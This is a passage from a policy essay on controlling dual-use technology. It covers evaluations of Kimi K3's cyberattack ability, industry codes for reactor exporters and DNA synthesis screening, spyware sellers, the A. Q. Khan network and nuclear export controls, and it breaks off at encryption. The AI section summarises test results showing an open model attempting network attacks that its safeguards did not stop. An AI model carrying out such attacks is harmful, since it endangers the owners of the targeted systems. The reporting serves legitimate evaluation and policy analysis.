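Moonshot put its next model, Kimi K3, online on 16 July and published the parameters on 27 July. The download is 1.56 terabytes (Willison 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). An H200 chip holds 141 gigabytes, so a user would need at least twelve just to load the model. In practice that means two eight-chip servers, which together cost perhaps $800,000. Most individual criminals couldn't afford to buy them, but a government or a large company easily could, and cloud companies rent such servers by the hour.

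*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports tests that AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), ran on Kimi K3 before its parameters came out. The first test, ExploitBench, gives a model 41 real flaws in V8, the software that runs web code in the Chrome browser, and measures how far the model gets towards a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32 percent, against 24 percent for GLM-5.2. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious result, running any code the attacker chooses on the target's computer, while the best closed models achieved it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

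The second test simulated a company's network of about twenty computers. A complete attack took 32 steps, which would take a human expert roughly twenty hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It finished the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two strongest closed models finished in six and seven of theirs. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 could attack a small, poorly defended company by itself once someone had given it a way in. Real networks may be harder to attack, because the simulated one had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

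Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. The testers had switched off the American models' outer safeguards to measure the most those models could do. With the safeguards on, as they are for ordinary customers, the American models would be much less helpful for an attack. The practical gap for a criminal was therefore smaller than the difference in scores, and Kimi K3, though weaker, may have been more useful on some tasks. The assessment was preliminary, and its estimate of Kimi K3's overall ability came from ExploitBench alone.

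The gap soon extended to more dangerous abilities. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and its parameters in November. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the model matched Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks with stronger defences, though neither model finished the hardest one. In June, Anthropic had limited Mythos 5 to a few trusted partners, and the US government had then cut off their access too. About five months later, anyone could download a model with similar hacking ability on these tests. Staged access gave defenders those five months, which helped if they used the time to fix their systems.

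Selling access to a model online may also help rivals build open models, because a developer can train its own model partly on another model's answers. In July the White House adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of doing this with Fable. China's Commerce Ministry rejected the accusation and said that companies in both countries commonly use the method, according to a translation in CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*. Fable 5 had been on public sale for only about eighteen days when Kimi K3 appeared, so its answers probably contributed only to the last stages of training, if at all.

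### The case for open release

Open-weight models give buyers the security that the United States would not promise Europe. A hospital can run one on its own computers without sending patients' records to a foreign company, and a researcher can count on having the same model next year. AISI acknowledges these benefits and notes that some safety research, including some of its own, needs access to the parameters. Open release also keeps a few companies and two governments from deciding who may use the technology.

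An independent AI supply is often cheaper as well. AISI compared pairs of models on the cost of tasks that both models always solved. GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task, against $15.17 for Anthropic's Opus 4.6, and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28, against $12.50 for Opus 4.5. Price alone can therefore justify an independent AI supply, unlike a small national enrichment plant. However, these figures use advertised online prices, and a company that runs its own servers also pays for them when they are idle. Lower prices also don't help a buyer that needs abilities only the best closed models have.

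Open models help defenders too. A bank outside the small group with access to Mythos 5 can use an open model to search its own software for flaws. Caixin Global (2026) reported that in late July Nvidia's Jensen Huang led an open letter arguing that open models are vital for security and innovation. Huang has a commercial interest, since everyone who runs an open model needs chips, but the point about defenders is sound. Attackers get the same tool at the same time, though, and defenders have to deal with every flaw because an attacker needs only one that is unpatched.

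Another argument is that one more open release adds little risk when similar models are already free to download. This is convincing for most releases, but it doesn't apply to the first open model to reach a new level of capability. AISI says Kimi K3.1 Pro was such a model for hacking.

Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) notes that US regulators have no direct control over what a Chinese company publishes. David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, argues that requiring approval for American models would slow American companies while Chinese ones carried on. Anthropic wants the government to have the legal power to block models that fail independent safety tests. Sacks is right that this power would not have stopped the release of Kimi K3. It could still delay the most dangerous abilities if American companies reach them first,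 as they did with Mythos 5, and if Chinese developers need several months to catch up.

The White House has tried to preserve open development while punishing copying. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reports that officials had considered putting Chinese AI companies on the Entity List, and that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened to do so over the alleged copying. A listing would hurt Moonshot's business, but people around the world would keep the model files they had already downloaded. It would also put at risk European users who chose Chinese models to escape American control, which is why Woodward and Rogoyski call open weights a politically exposed hedge.

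The developer has the last real chance to limit an open model, before it publishes the parameters. When Moonshot introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro, it said it had reduced the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks (AsiaOne, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, 2026). AISI's tests suggest that much of that ability remained.

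## Rules that sellers set for themselves

Companies sometimes refuse sales that the law allows. AI companies deny accounts to some customers they distrust, and many synthetic DNA companies won't make genes from a dangerous virus for customers they don't know. Companies lose money by refusing these sales, and they usually do so for one of four reasons.

The first reason sellers set rules for themselves is reputation. After the Fukushima accident in March 2011, Germany decided to close all its nuclear plants, although none of them had failed. One company's disaster can therefore drive away its competitors' customers. *NuPoC as Corporate Responsibility*, by the Japan Atomic Industrial Forum (JAIF), a trade association, makes this point more generally. It compares reactor builders with oil, clothing and drug companies that wrote shared rules after seeing how public anger could hurt business.

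Liability can be a stronger motive because it falls on a particular company. In 2010, India passed a law that gave the operator of a nuclear plant unusually broad rights to recover accident costs from its suppliers. Russia continued to build reactors in India, but for years the law was a main reason American companies signed no contracts to do so.

Companies also write rules hoping to avoid or shape stricter government rules. They may follow a large customer's wishes, too. A German DNA company adopted a better screening tool because its customers wanted to qualify for American research grants, according to *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), a strategy paper from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank.

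### How a careless firm wins the orders

Suppose two companies sell the same kind of synthetic DNA. Each would earn $100,000 a year if neither checked its customers and nothing ever went wrong. Checking costs a company $10,000 a year. It also delays orders, so a careless company takes a fifth of a careful rival's business, worth $20,000. Each careless company also costs both companies an average of $15,000 a year each, because an attack using its DNA would hurt the whole industry.

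The table shows what one company earns, in thousands of dollars, under three sets of rules.

| | Careful, rival careful | Careless, rival careful | Careful, rival careless | Careless, rival careless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No outside rule | 90 | 105 | 55 | 70 |
| Purchasing rule for 40% of orders | 90 | 57 | 103 | 30 |
| Legal duty with a fine | 90 | 85 | 55 | 50 |

With no outside rule, each company earns $90,000 if both are careful and $70,000 if both are careless, so they have a good reason to write a code together. But whatever its rival does, each company earns $15,000 more by breaking the code. This is the free-rider problem, in which everyone benefits from a precaution but each would rather have others pay for it.

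Now suppose that government-funded laboratories place 40 percent of each company's orders and may buy only from careful sellers. A careless company loses those orders to a careful rival, and if both are careless, the laboratories buy elsewhere. Being careful is now more profitable whatever the rival does. In this example, the rule has that effect once it covers more than an eighth of orders. But a company that neither has nor wants government-funded customers loses nothing by staying careless.

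A legal duty also applies to that seller if it is within the country's jurisdiction. A 10 percent chance of a $200,000 fine costs a careless company $20,000 on average, which is more than the $15,000 it gains from carelessness. If inspectors caught only 5 percent of careless companies, the expected fine would fall to $10,000 and carelessness would again be profitable.

### The reactor exporters' code

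In October 2008 the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington research institute, brought together the companies that export nuclear power plants. Eleven of them drafted a code over three years and seven rounds of talks, according to JAIF's *History* (2020). In September 2011 nine companies from Canada, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States adopted the code, called the Principles of Conduct (Carnegie Endowment's *World's leading nuclear power companies adopt principles of conduct*, 2011). World Nuclear News, the industry's news service, described the nine as all the current exporters of reactors (*Reactor vendors sign up to code*).

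The six principles in the Nuclear Power Plant Exporters' Principles of Conduct cover safety, security, the environment and nuclear waste, compensation for accidents, non-proliferation, and ethics. Most international rules on nuclear exports concerned weapons and applied to governments. In the Carnegie Endowment's *Announcing the Nuclear Power Plant Exporters' Principles of Conduct* (2011), Jessica Mathews, the Endowment's president, pointed out that these rules did not explicitly apply to private companies. Sellers that follow the code judge the buyer before signing a contract, which partly fills that gap.

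The *Nuclear Power Plant and Reactor Exporters' Principles of Conduct* (2015) lists what a seller should look for in the buyer's country. The country should belong to the Convention on Nuclear Safety, or intend to join before the plant starts. It should have a regulator and trained industry, or credible plans for them, and a strategy for its waste. Before the fuel arrives, it should also have a system in force for compensating the public. A company that followed these principles would find it hard to sell a reactor to a government that had not planned how to run it.

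The compensation principle also protects the seller. One of the arrangements it recommends makes the plant's operator solely liable for an accident, which is what the companies wanted from India. The code is most credible where, as here, good conduct also serves the sellers' interests.

The reactor sellers' principles add least on proliferation. Companies promise to obey their own countries' export laws, to favour designs that make misuse harder, and to tell their governments about serious concerns. If the buyer leaves the non-proliferation treaty or tests a nuclear bomb, the seller consults its government and follows its instructions. The companies only "welcome" agreements that require the IAEA's Additional Protocol. None of the principles commits a company to refuse to sell a reactor when its government has approved the sale.

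The nuclear plant companies' code of conduct was not meant to block sales. "This is not a denial regime," Ariel Levite of Carnegie told AFP. AFP's *Nuclear plant firms adopt landmark code of conduct* (2011) also reported that some companies had already applied the standards with possible customers. The requirement that buyers join the safety convention did little to restrain a Russian company whose government wanted to sell to Iran, although AFP reported that it would rule out Iran and North Korea. Russia's Atomstroyexport, one of the nine adopters, had just connected Iran's Bushehr reactor to the grid. In November 2014, while Iran was still outside the convention, Russia's nuclear industry signed a contract for two more reactors there. The sale may not have broken the code, since a buyer only needs to have indicated that it intends to join.

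No exporter seems to have publicly named a sale that it refused because of the code. The code may have improved some contracts by giving a salesman a reason to ask about waste or an engineer a standard to cite. AREVA, the French reactor builder, passed the code on to its own suppliers with a letter recommending it (AREVA's *Nuclear Power Plant Exporters' Principles of Conduct* (2013)). Outsiders cannot tell how much difference any of this made.

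The companies reviewed their own compliance. Each chose how to apply the code, and they met occasionally to compare experiences. Carnegie Endowment's *World's Leading Nuclear Power Plant Exporting Companies Hold Fourth Meeting* (2013) describes a session in Toronto at which seven companies updated one another and discussed one successful nuclear programme as a case study. The companies had also updated their antitrust guidelines, because competitors who discuss their customers can easily break competition law. Governments in the Nuclear Suppliers Group tell one another about refused sales, but the companies would take a legal risk if they did the same.

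By 2016 the American company Babcock & Wilcox and Russia's Rusatom Overseas had joined, and the Carnegie Endowment's *Nuclear Power Plant Exporters' Principles of Conduct* no longer listed Atomstroyexport. China was the important absence. The China National Nuclear Corporation helped draft the principles but did not adopt them. Another Chinese company, SNPTC, came to Toronto as an observer while it considered joining, but had not joined by 2016. Carnegie suspended the project that year. Three Japanese companies restated their commitment on a later JAIF page, but by then Russian and Chinese companies were winning most foreign orders.

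### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

DNA companies make genetic material to order, usually for medical and biological research. In 2002 scientists built a working poliovirus from synthetic DNA, which showed that a customer might be able to obtain a virus without having a sample of it. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) describes how private groups had developed screening software for the industry by the mid-2000s, before the US government had given companies any guidance.

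In 2009 several leading companies formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium. Its members agreed to check both the customer and the order, keep records, and report suspicious requests to the authorities, according to The Scientist's *Biotechs Bolster Biosecurity to Safeguard the Future of Nucleic Acid Sequencing*. Software compares each order with lists of genes from dangerous organisms. If it finds a match, an employee looks at what the customer does and whether the request makes sense.

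Screening DNA orders rarely blocks honest customers. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* (2024) reports a test of the screening system SecureDNA on more than 67 million units of DNA that companies in the United States, Europe and China had already made for customers. Over 99 percent of the sequences passed. The developers estimated that if every company in the world used the system, it would initially reject fewer than 100 orders a day.

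Checking the customer costs more. IFP cites a study in which a human reviewer cost $14.04 per customer, while an AI-assisted check cost $1.18 and was at least as accurate. A company with 10,000 customers would save about $129,000 by switching. But lower costs alone don't solve the free-rider problem. If checks cost $1,000 instead of $10,000 in the example above, the gain from carelessness would fall from $15,000 to $6,000, and a company that cared only about profit would still skip them.

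The other incentives are weak. Nobody is known to have made a weapon from synthetic DNA, so companies tend to think the danger is small. ACSH, an American science advocacy group, notes that the consortium's members knew they might face lawsuits after an attack. But without good records, investigators would struggle to trace the DNA to its maker, so a company that keeps none may reduce its legal risk.

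### Thirty-six of thirty-eight

The consortium has long said that its members account for about 80 percent of the world's gene synthesis capacity. Share of capacity is the wrong measure of coverage, because roughly 200 companies make gene-length DNA and a malicious customer needs only one of them to accept the order, however small its market share.

In October 2023, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tested 38 companies by ordering genetic material from them under FBI oversight. Thirty-six filled the orders. According to a summary published by the University of Nebraska Medical Center, the researchers received all the genetic material needed to recreate the 1918 influenza virus. Kevin Esvelt, whose laboratory ran the test, stresses in *It shouldn't be easy to buy synthetic DNA fragments* that some of these companies screened their orders. The consortium's problem therefore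 included inadequate checks as well as companies that made none.

One test by a group that campaigns for stricter screening should not settle the matter. Experts also argued about the methods of a 2025 study with a similar finding. But IFP says several unpublished studies involving industry and governments supported the general conclusion that screening was inadequate. More tests should follow, because they are the only good way to find out whether screening is adequate. EBRC's *End-to-End Stress Testing (E2EST) of DNA Synthesis Screening*, from an American association of biological engineers, set out plans for such tests in 2024 and 2025, using different kinds of customers and orders.

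AI has made the checks harder to design. *CRC-Screen* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Wittmann and colleagues that found existing tools could miss AI-designed versions of dangerous proteins. After their makers updated them, the tools caught about 97 percent of the versions most likely to work. Google DeepMind has since shown that a design program can put a hidden mark in the proteins it creates, which a DNA company could look for (NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility*). This would help only with designs from programs that add the mark.

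Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian (2026) work at Sentinel Bio, a charity that funds much of the work on DNA screening. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, they say they expect better software to keep up, but that screening may prove less robust than they had hoped, in which case they would put less effort into it.

### How much coverage is enough

IFP argues that screening can still work when one company is careless. It compares screening to LoJack, a hidden radio transmitter for finding stolen cars. Car theft fell sharply in American cities that introduced LoJack, although fewer than 2 percent of cars had it, because thieves could not tell which cars did. Similarly, a malicious customer who doesn't know which companies screen orders risks a police investigation with every attempt.

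In IFP's own model, however, raising the share of companies that screen from 10 to 20 percent achieves almost nothing. The benefit grows quickly above 50 or 60 percent, and IFP's target is more than 80 percent by 2030. The model's results depend on guesses about how attackers behave, since there have been no attacks to study.

A screening law in one country would not be enough. The United States has about 25 percent of the companies that make gene-length DNA, the EU 11 percent and China 33 percent. If every American and European company screened and nobody else did, coverage would be 36 percent, well below the level at which screening has a large benefit in the model. China's participation matters more than any other country's because it would raise coverage to 69 percent. Some companies elsewhere already screen voluntarily, so actual coverage would be higher than these figures.

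### From pledge to purchasing rule

The United States chose to work through buyers. In April 2024 the White House told researchers with federal life-science funding to buy only from companies that screened (ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*). A company could qualify by declaring that it screened. Molecular Assemblies' *Attestation to White House Nucleic Acid Screening Framework* is one such declaration, a short paragraph on the company's website. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework.

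The replacement policy came on 5 November 2026, fifteen months late. Under it, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will write the standards, test the screening software and send trial orders to sellers. Sellers must check their customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that the policy also covers benchtop machines, which print DNA in the customer's own laboratory. New machines will have to refuse any job that approved software has not cleared. The rules take full effect in October 2027.

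The penalties fall on the buyer. Laboratories that break the rule can lose their funding immediately and be barred from further funding for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against a whole university. Universities will therefore have good reason to watch what their staff buy, so the government won't have to inspect every seller.

The policy doesn't cover privately funded laboratories or the sellers that serve only them. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (Wang, 2026), a Chinese summary of a report in the journal *Science*, quotes the Stanford biologist Drew Endy. He called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress but was unsure whether NIST would get the money to do its part. A later president could also withdraw the policy.

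Another problem is that buyers need to know which sellers they may use, so the government will publish a list of them, according to CITI Program's guide for research institutions, *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. IFP had warned against such lists because they remove the uncertainty that its car-theft comparison depends on. A law that covered every seller would largely avoid this problem, since nobody would have to identify the careful ones.

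Major American DNA companies have endorsed legislation to require screening across the US market, and bills are before both houses of Congress. GEN's *Open Letter* (June 2026) also called for mandatory screening, and its signatories include OpenAI's Sam Altman and the Nobel laureate David Baker. The companies already pay for checks that their competitors skip, and this free-rider problem explains their support well enough without assuming that they want to burden smaller competitors.

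European rules are less advanced. Britain issued voluntary guidance in October 2024 and has since made mandatory screening a priority. IFP cites an estimate that British society would gain £3.50 for every £1 spent on it, though such estimates depend heavily on the assumed chance of a pandemic. The European Commission included screening duties in the Biotech Act it proposed in December 2025. In *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, Hopkins (2026) thinks American purchasing rules may spread screening abroad faster than diplomacy does, because foreign companies want American customers. The German company's new software is a small piece of evidence for this.

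### Spyware and the customer who is the danger

Police forces and intelligence agencies buy commercial spyware to take over a person's phone remotely, read the messages and switch on the microphone. Customer screening, which DNA companies use mainly to check that a customer is who it claims to be, works badly for spyware. The seller already knows that its customer is a government, and has to guess whose phone that government will attack.

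The best-known spyware seller is NSO Group, the Israeli company that makes Pegasus. It needed a licence from Israel's defence ministry for each export, and in 2019 it also adopted its own human rights policy. In 2021 it said that it had turned down more than $300 million of business on human rights grounds and had cut off five customers since 2016, at a cost of over $100 million. Nobody outside the company could check these figures. If they are right, NSO gave up far more money under its policy than the reactor exporters are known to have given up under theirs. Weeks after NSO's statement, a group of news organisations reported that its customers had used Pegasus against journalists, activists and lawyers in many countries. NSO disputed much of the reporting.

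On 3 November 2021 the US Commerce Department put NSO and a smaller Israeli company, Candiru, on the Entity List, the export blacklist that it later used against Megaspeed. NSO lost easy access to American suppliers, which made it harder to run and frightened its lenders, although the listing did not forbid anyone to buy Pegasus. The credit agency Moody's soon warned that NSO might default on debts of about $500 million. Israel reportedly cut the number of countries to which its companies could sell such tools from 102 to 37. In August 2022 NSO dismissed about 100 of its 700 staff, replaced its chief executive and said it would concentrate on NATO countries.

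In March 2023 President Biden barred federal agencies from using commercial spyware that threatened American security or that foreign governments had used to abuse human rights. Agencies could still buy from other companies, so the order gave sellers a reason to choose their customers carefully. The FBI had bought a Pegasus licence for testing a few years earlier, which suggests that the American market was valuable to sellers.

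Paragon, another Israeli company, built its business around these rules. It said it sold only to democracies, and in 2024 it won a $2 million contract from the US immigration agency, ICE. An American investment firm bought Paragon that December for a reported $500 million or more. In 2025, a group of American investors bought NSO for a reported price in the tens of millions, though investors had valued it at about $1 billion in 2019. NSO also had heavy debts and a lawsuit, so the blacklist doesn't explain the whole difference, but being acceptable to Washington was still worth a great deal.

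A seller's own rules do not guarantee good conduct by its customers. In January 2025 WhatsApp said that Paragon's spyware had targeted about 90 of its users, including an Italian journalist. Paragon then stopped serving the Italian government, a paying customer, but it acted after WhatsApp had exposed the problem.

### The Pall Mall Process and the easing of sanctions

Britain and France started the Pall Mall Process in February 2024 to agree on international rules for the trade in hacking tools. More than twenty governments signed its first declaration, along with technology companies such as Google and Microsoft. Greece signed soon after a domestic spyware scandal, but Israel, where several leading sellers are based, did not. In April 2025 a similar number of governments supported a voluntary code of practice for how states license, buy and use the tools. The code may help officials who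 want stricter national rules, but by itself it doesn't penalize governments or companies that ignore it.

The American measures were much stronger, though they depended on who was in office. The Biden administration blacklisted Intellexa, a group of companies that sells the Predator spyware, and in 2024 it froze the American assets of the group's founder and several associates. Researchers continued to find Predator in use. In December 2025 the Treasury lifted the sanctions on three people it had linked to the group.

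The purchasing rule loosened as well. Biden's White House had held up ICE's contract with Paragon while officials checked whether it complied with the 2023 order, but the Trump administration let the contract go ahead in August 2025. That November, NSO's new owners made David Friedman, Trump's former ambassador to Israel, its executive chairman, and Friedman hoped to sell to American agencies. A spyware company that had once expected to lose business by serving abusive governments could now reasonably hope to win it back by changing owners and lobbying.

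NSO also faced pressure from the courts. WhatsApp sued it in 2019 over attacks on about 1,400 users. In May 2025 a jury awarded WhatsApp $167 million in punitive damages, and in October the judge reduced the sum to about $4 million but ordered NSO to stop targeting WhatsApp. NSO had said that such an order could put it out of business. The order could hurt NSO more than the damages, because the company sells access to phones and WhatsApp is the world's most popular messaging service.

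### Who can see a breach

The three industries differ greatly in how easily anyone can notice a breach.

| Rules | What a seller could lose | How anyone would know |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor exporters' principles | Reputation | Companies described their own conduct to one another |
| DNA consortium's screening | Reputation | Researchers placed test orders |
| US policy on DNA purchases | Customers with federal funding | NIST tests, customer reports and eight years of records |
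| NSO's human rights policy | Reputation | NSO investigated its own customers |
| US measures against spyware | American suppliers, federal contracts and access to banks | Researchers and phone companies found infections |

DNA screening is the easiest to test, because an outsider can pose as a customer and a single order costs little. The test directly measures whether the company would have shipped the order. Outsiders cannot test reactor exporters this way. Only a few reactors are sold each year, and the negotiations are secret, so even an honest exporter would find it hard to prove that the code of conduct had changed its behaviour.

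Outsiders discover misuse of spyware only after it has harmed someone. Investigators at the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab and Amnesty International examine victims' phones, and companies such as WhatsApp and Apple look for attacks on their own systems. They have found far more misuse than the sellers' own reviews have made public. But they miss some infections, so a seller whose spyware is harder to detect will look more responsible than it is.

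## Smuggling, home production and free copying

A seller's rules bind only its own customers. A government or group that fails the seller's checks or won't accept its terms can still buy from a smuggler, build the technology at home or, if it is software, copy it.

A smuggler's customer usually needs many deliveries, while someone who wants a program needs only one copy. If officials catch one shipment in twenty, they have a 64 percent chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of catching at least one of twenty shipments, and a single seizure can expose the whole operation. If they stop 95 percent of attempts to take a program abroad, the chance that at least one of a hundred attempts succeeds is still more than 99 percent (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰).

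### A. Q. Khan's export business

A. Q. Khan took Urenco's centrifuge designs to Pakistan in the mid-1970s, along with contact details for nearly 100 companies that supplied the industry. *A. Q. Khan Nuclear Chronology* (Laufer, 2005) describes how Khan first used such companies to equip Pakistan's programme. Around the mid-1980s he reportedly began ordering twice what Pakistan needed, and he sold the surplus through many of the same channels. Western intelligence agencies apparently missed the change because they thought he was still only buying.

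Khan's customers were governments that lawful suppliers would not serve. Iran probably received its first goods around 1989 and Libya in 1997. Libya alone reportedly paid more than $100 million. North Korea was also a customer, but the dates are very uncertain. An Iraqi memo suggests that Khan also made Iraq an offer in 1990, and that the Iraqis turned it down because they suspected a sting.

Much of the work went to ordinary firms. In December 2001 Khan's deputy, B. S. A. Tahir, signed a $13 million contract with an engineering company in Malaysia, whose representatives later said they thought the parts were for the oil and gas industry in Dubai. Tahir ran a computer company in Dubai that served as cover for the network's shipping and money laundering, according to Bush's *Remarks at the National Defense University* (2004). Other agents set up front companies to deceive legitimate manufacturers.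 The head of the IAEA, Mohamed ElBaradei, said Khan had negotiated with people in 20 countries, according to *The Khan network* by RUSI, a British defence institute.

In *Nuclear Black Markets*, testimony to the US Congress, Fitzpatrick (2007) explained that Khan's network put its workshops and shipping centres in countries with weak export laws, and that in some of them it broke no law. Khan could offer nearly everything a customer needed to make highly enriched uranium, which no private seller had done before.

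It is unclear how private the business was. Pakistan's government said Khan had acted alone, but in 1999 it had published an advertisement explaining how to export nuclear equipment, including centrifuges. According to RUSI's article, few experts believed the Pakistani army knew nothing. At a Carnegie Endowment discussion (2010), the political scientist Matthew Kroenig argued that states are especially worrying suppliers because they have the means to undermine export controls.

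American and British intelligence agencies eventually infiltrated the network. In October 2003 German and Italian authorities stopped a German-owned ship, the BBC China, on its way to Libya with centrifuge parts from the Malaysian factory. Libya was already discussing its weapons programmes with the United States and Britain, and in December it gave up the programmes. Khan confessed on Pakistani television on 4 February 2004, and President Musharraf pardoned him soon afterwards. In March another container of parts reached Libya, and the Libyan leader, Muammar Gaddafi, reported it to the Americans and the IAEA.

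The investigators let the network keep running while they learned about it. Laufer writes that American officials twice persuaded the Dutch not to arrest Khan, so that they could keep watching him. By 2000 the two governments knew he was supplying Libya, but the network ran for about three more years.

### What the customers got for their money

The political scientist Montgomery, in *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies*, argues that Khan's help slowed his customers down. He sold them a poor design that Urenco had abandoned. The plans were incomplete and came without the original engineers' tacit knowledge, the skill people learn only by practice. Khan himself said that Iran and Libya lacked the infrastructure, trained staff and know-how. Because his customers all used similar parts, the discovery of the network also exposed their programmes and helped other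 governments sabotage Iran's.

Fitzpatrick took a much darker view, telling Congress that Khan's help let Iran skip many steps and that Libya might have had a bomb by 2007 if it had not given up. The two also differ on North Korea. Montgomery points out that its first nuclear test, in 2006, used plutonium, so Khan's centrifuges did not speed it up. Fitzpatrick says that the discovery of the centrifuge deal destroyed a 1994 agreement that had restrained North Korea's plutonium programme, and that this led to the test.

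Both could be right about North Korea, since a secret purchase can wreck an agreement years before it produces any bomb material. Montgomery has the better case on Libya, which still had no working enrichment plant after six years as a customer. Iran is harder to judge, because nobody knows how quickly its engineers would have succeeded with their own design.

### Resolution 1540

President Bush had asked the United Nations in September 2003 for a resolution requiring strict export controls everywhere. He repeated the request a week after Khan's confession. *Appendix 11A*, from the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, describes how the United States negotiated the text with the other permanent members of the Security Council. Other governments were uneasy about it, and the Council held an open meeting on 22 April 2004 to hear their views. It adopted the resolution six days later.

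The UN Security Council's *Resolution 1540* (2004) bars states from helping non-state actors get nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and requires states to outlaw such activity. States must also control exports of related materials, including goods that only pass through their ports, as Khan's did in Dubai. The controls must cover brokers, finance and end users, and carry civil or criminal penalties. According to Chatham House, a British foreign-policy institute, these duties bind even states that never agreed to them, because the Council acted under Chapter VII of the UN Charter.

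Resolution 1540 closed an important gap on paper. The Nuclear Suppliers Group could set rules only for its members, whereas the resolution also applied to countries that had never thought of themselves as nuclear suppliers. But it requires only "appropriate effective" controls and leaves each government to decide what those are. Fitzpatrick reports that its drafters thought a universal standard was politically impossible, and he considers the lack of any verification a major defect. The Security Council set up a committee to study states' reports, at first for no more than two years, and has since extended the committee's mandate to 2032.

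Three years after the resolution, Fitzpatrick called the follow-through feeble. Many countries still had no export control laws, more had laws they did not apply, and only a handful investigated violations thoroughly. Of about 40 people publicly linked to Khan's network, only a few were in prison.

Market control can still make smuggling slower and more expensive. Fitzpatrick expected this to deter most sellers, but never all of them while demand lasted. Several of his proposals rely on trade. Countries that make advanced goods have good reason to restrict trade with shipping hubs that lack controls, so a hub can protect its business by adopting them. Manufacturers are also often the first to receive a suspicious enquiry. An IAEA programme invites them to report these enquiries, and the reports can reveal that one buyer has approached several unconnected companies. A ban on the trade would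 leave far fewer honest firms to notice such enquiries.

### Kemp's argument about home production

A state that makes its own centrifuges doesn't need a smuggler like Khan or a lawful supplier. Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, argues that nearly all states can now build them without foreign help or any goods that export controls could block. The basic machine dates from the 1960s and has hardly changed, while industry in most countries has improved a great deal.

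Kemp, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who once advised the State Department, examined 21 centrifuge programmes in 20 countries. He interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen nations, including Pakistan and Iran, according to MIT News' *3 Questions*. His main finding was that 14 countries succeeded with minimal equipment and few skilled people, according to Nextgov's *Expert* (2014). He thinks many or most developing countries could match those resources today, and that technology stopped being much of a barrier in the 1970s and 1980s.

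Most of the countries Kemp studied never built a bomb. Sweden and Italy, for example, developed centrifuges but not weapons. Kemp concludes that governments should worry less about access to technology and more about the threats and the desire for status that make leaders want nuclear weapons. He also proposes strengthening the norm against these weapons, so that leaders who seek them face disgrace instead of admiration.

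Kemp would keep export controls because he thinks they still limit the spread of better centrifuges and hinder other routes to a bomb. The difference between basic and better machines matters because a bomb needs far less enrichment work than a year's fuel for a large reactor. A country can therefore fail to build a commercially viable plant and still be able to make a few weapons. Japan's home-built centrifuges, for example, seem too unreliable for the fuel trade, but they might be adequate for a weapons program.

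### Replies to Kemp

Kemp's count doesn't give the odds for a typical developing country, because it includes only countries that had started a centrifuge programme. Governments that thought the task was beyond them would not appear in it. Besides building centrifuges, a weapons programme has to run many of them together for long periods, find uranium, and design a weapon, usually in secret.

An early American study supported half of Kemp's argument. The National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk* describes a report in which Union Carbide, a government contractor, found that even a relatively undeveloped country could build a secret centrifuge plant, but would need help from more experienced countries to do so quickly. If that is right, refusing to help would still delay the plant.

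Some states have failed outright. Kemp accepts that their own political and bureaucratic institutions left Libya, and possibly Iraq, unable to run the research programmes they needed, but adds that export controls make such weaknesses worse. Successful weapons programmes have also become slower. The political scientist Jacques Hymans calculated that those begun before 1970 took about seven years on average, while later ones took about 17. Hymans blames leaders who interfere with their scientists, but export controls tightened over the same period, so the figures cannot show how much each cause contributed to the delay.

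Montgomery, however, cites evidence from Kemp that Pakistan needed about six years to complete a centrifuge based on stolen foreign designs, while countries that developed simpler machines on their own took two years on average. These times are for finishing a centrifuge, not building a bomb, but they suggest that a government can lose years by copying an advanced foreign machine that its own industry isn't ready to make.

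Jenkins notes in *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation* that American nuclear experts have disagreed since 1945 about whether to restrict supply or reduce demand. The two approaches overlap more than this debate suggests. Kemp argues that most states capable of building a bomb have held back mainly because they value their economic and security ties with countries such as the United States. A government can endanger those ties by seeking a bomb even if it makes every part at home. Kemp's evidence is therefore a serious challenge to export bans on centrifuge technology, but a much weaker one to the use of trade as leverage.

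However, home production deprives suppliers of the monitoring that comes with trade. Kemp says centrifuge plants are extremely hard to detect, and a state that builds its own plants doesn't place suspicious orders abroad. Strict controls could push a determined government towards the route outsiders are least likely to notice.

### How encryption escaped its export limits

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. During the Cold War the US government treated it as a munition, and exporters needed a licence from the State Department. Licensing worked fairly well while encryption mostly came in machines that companies built for armies and embassies.

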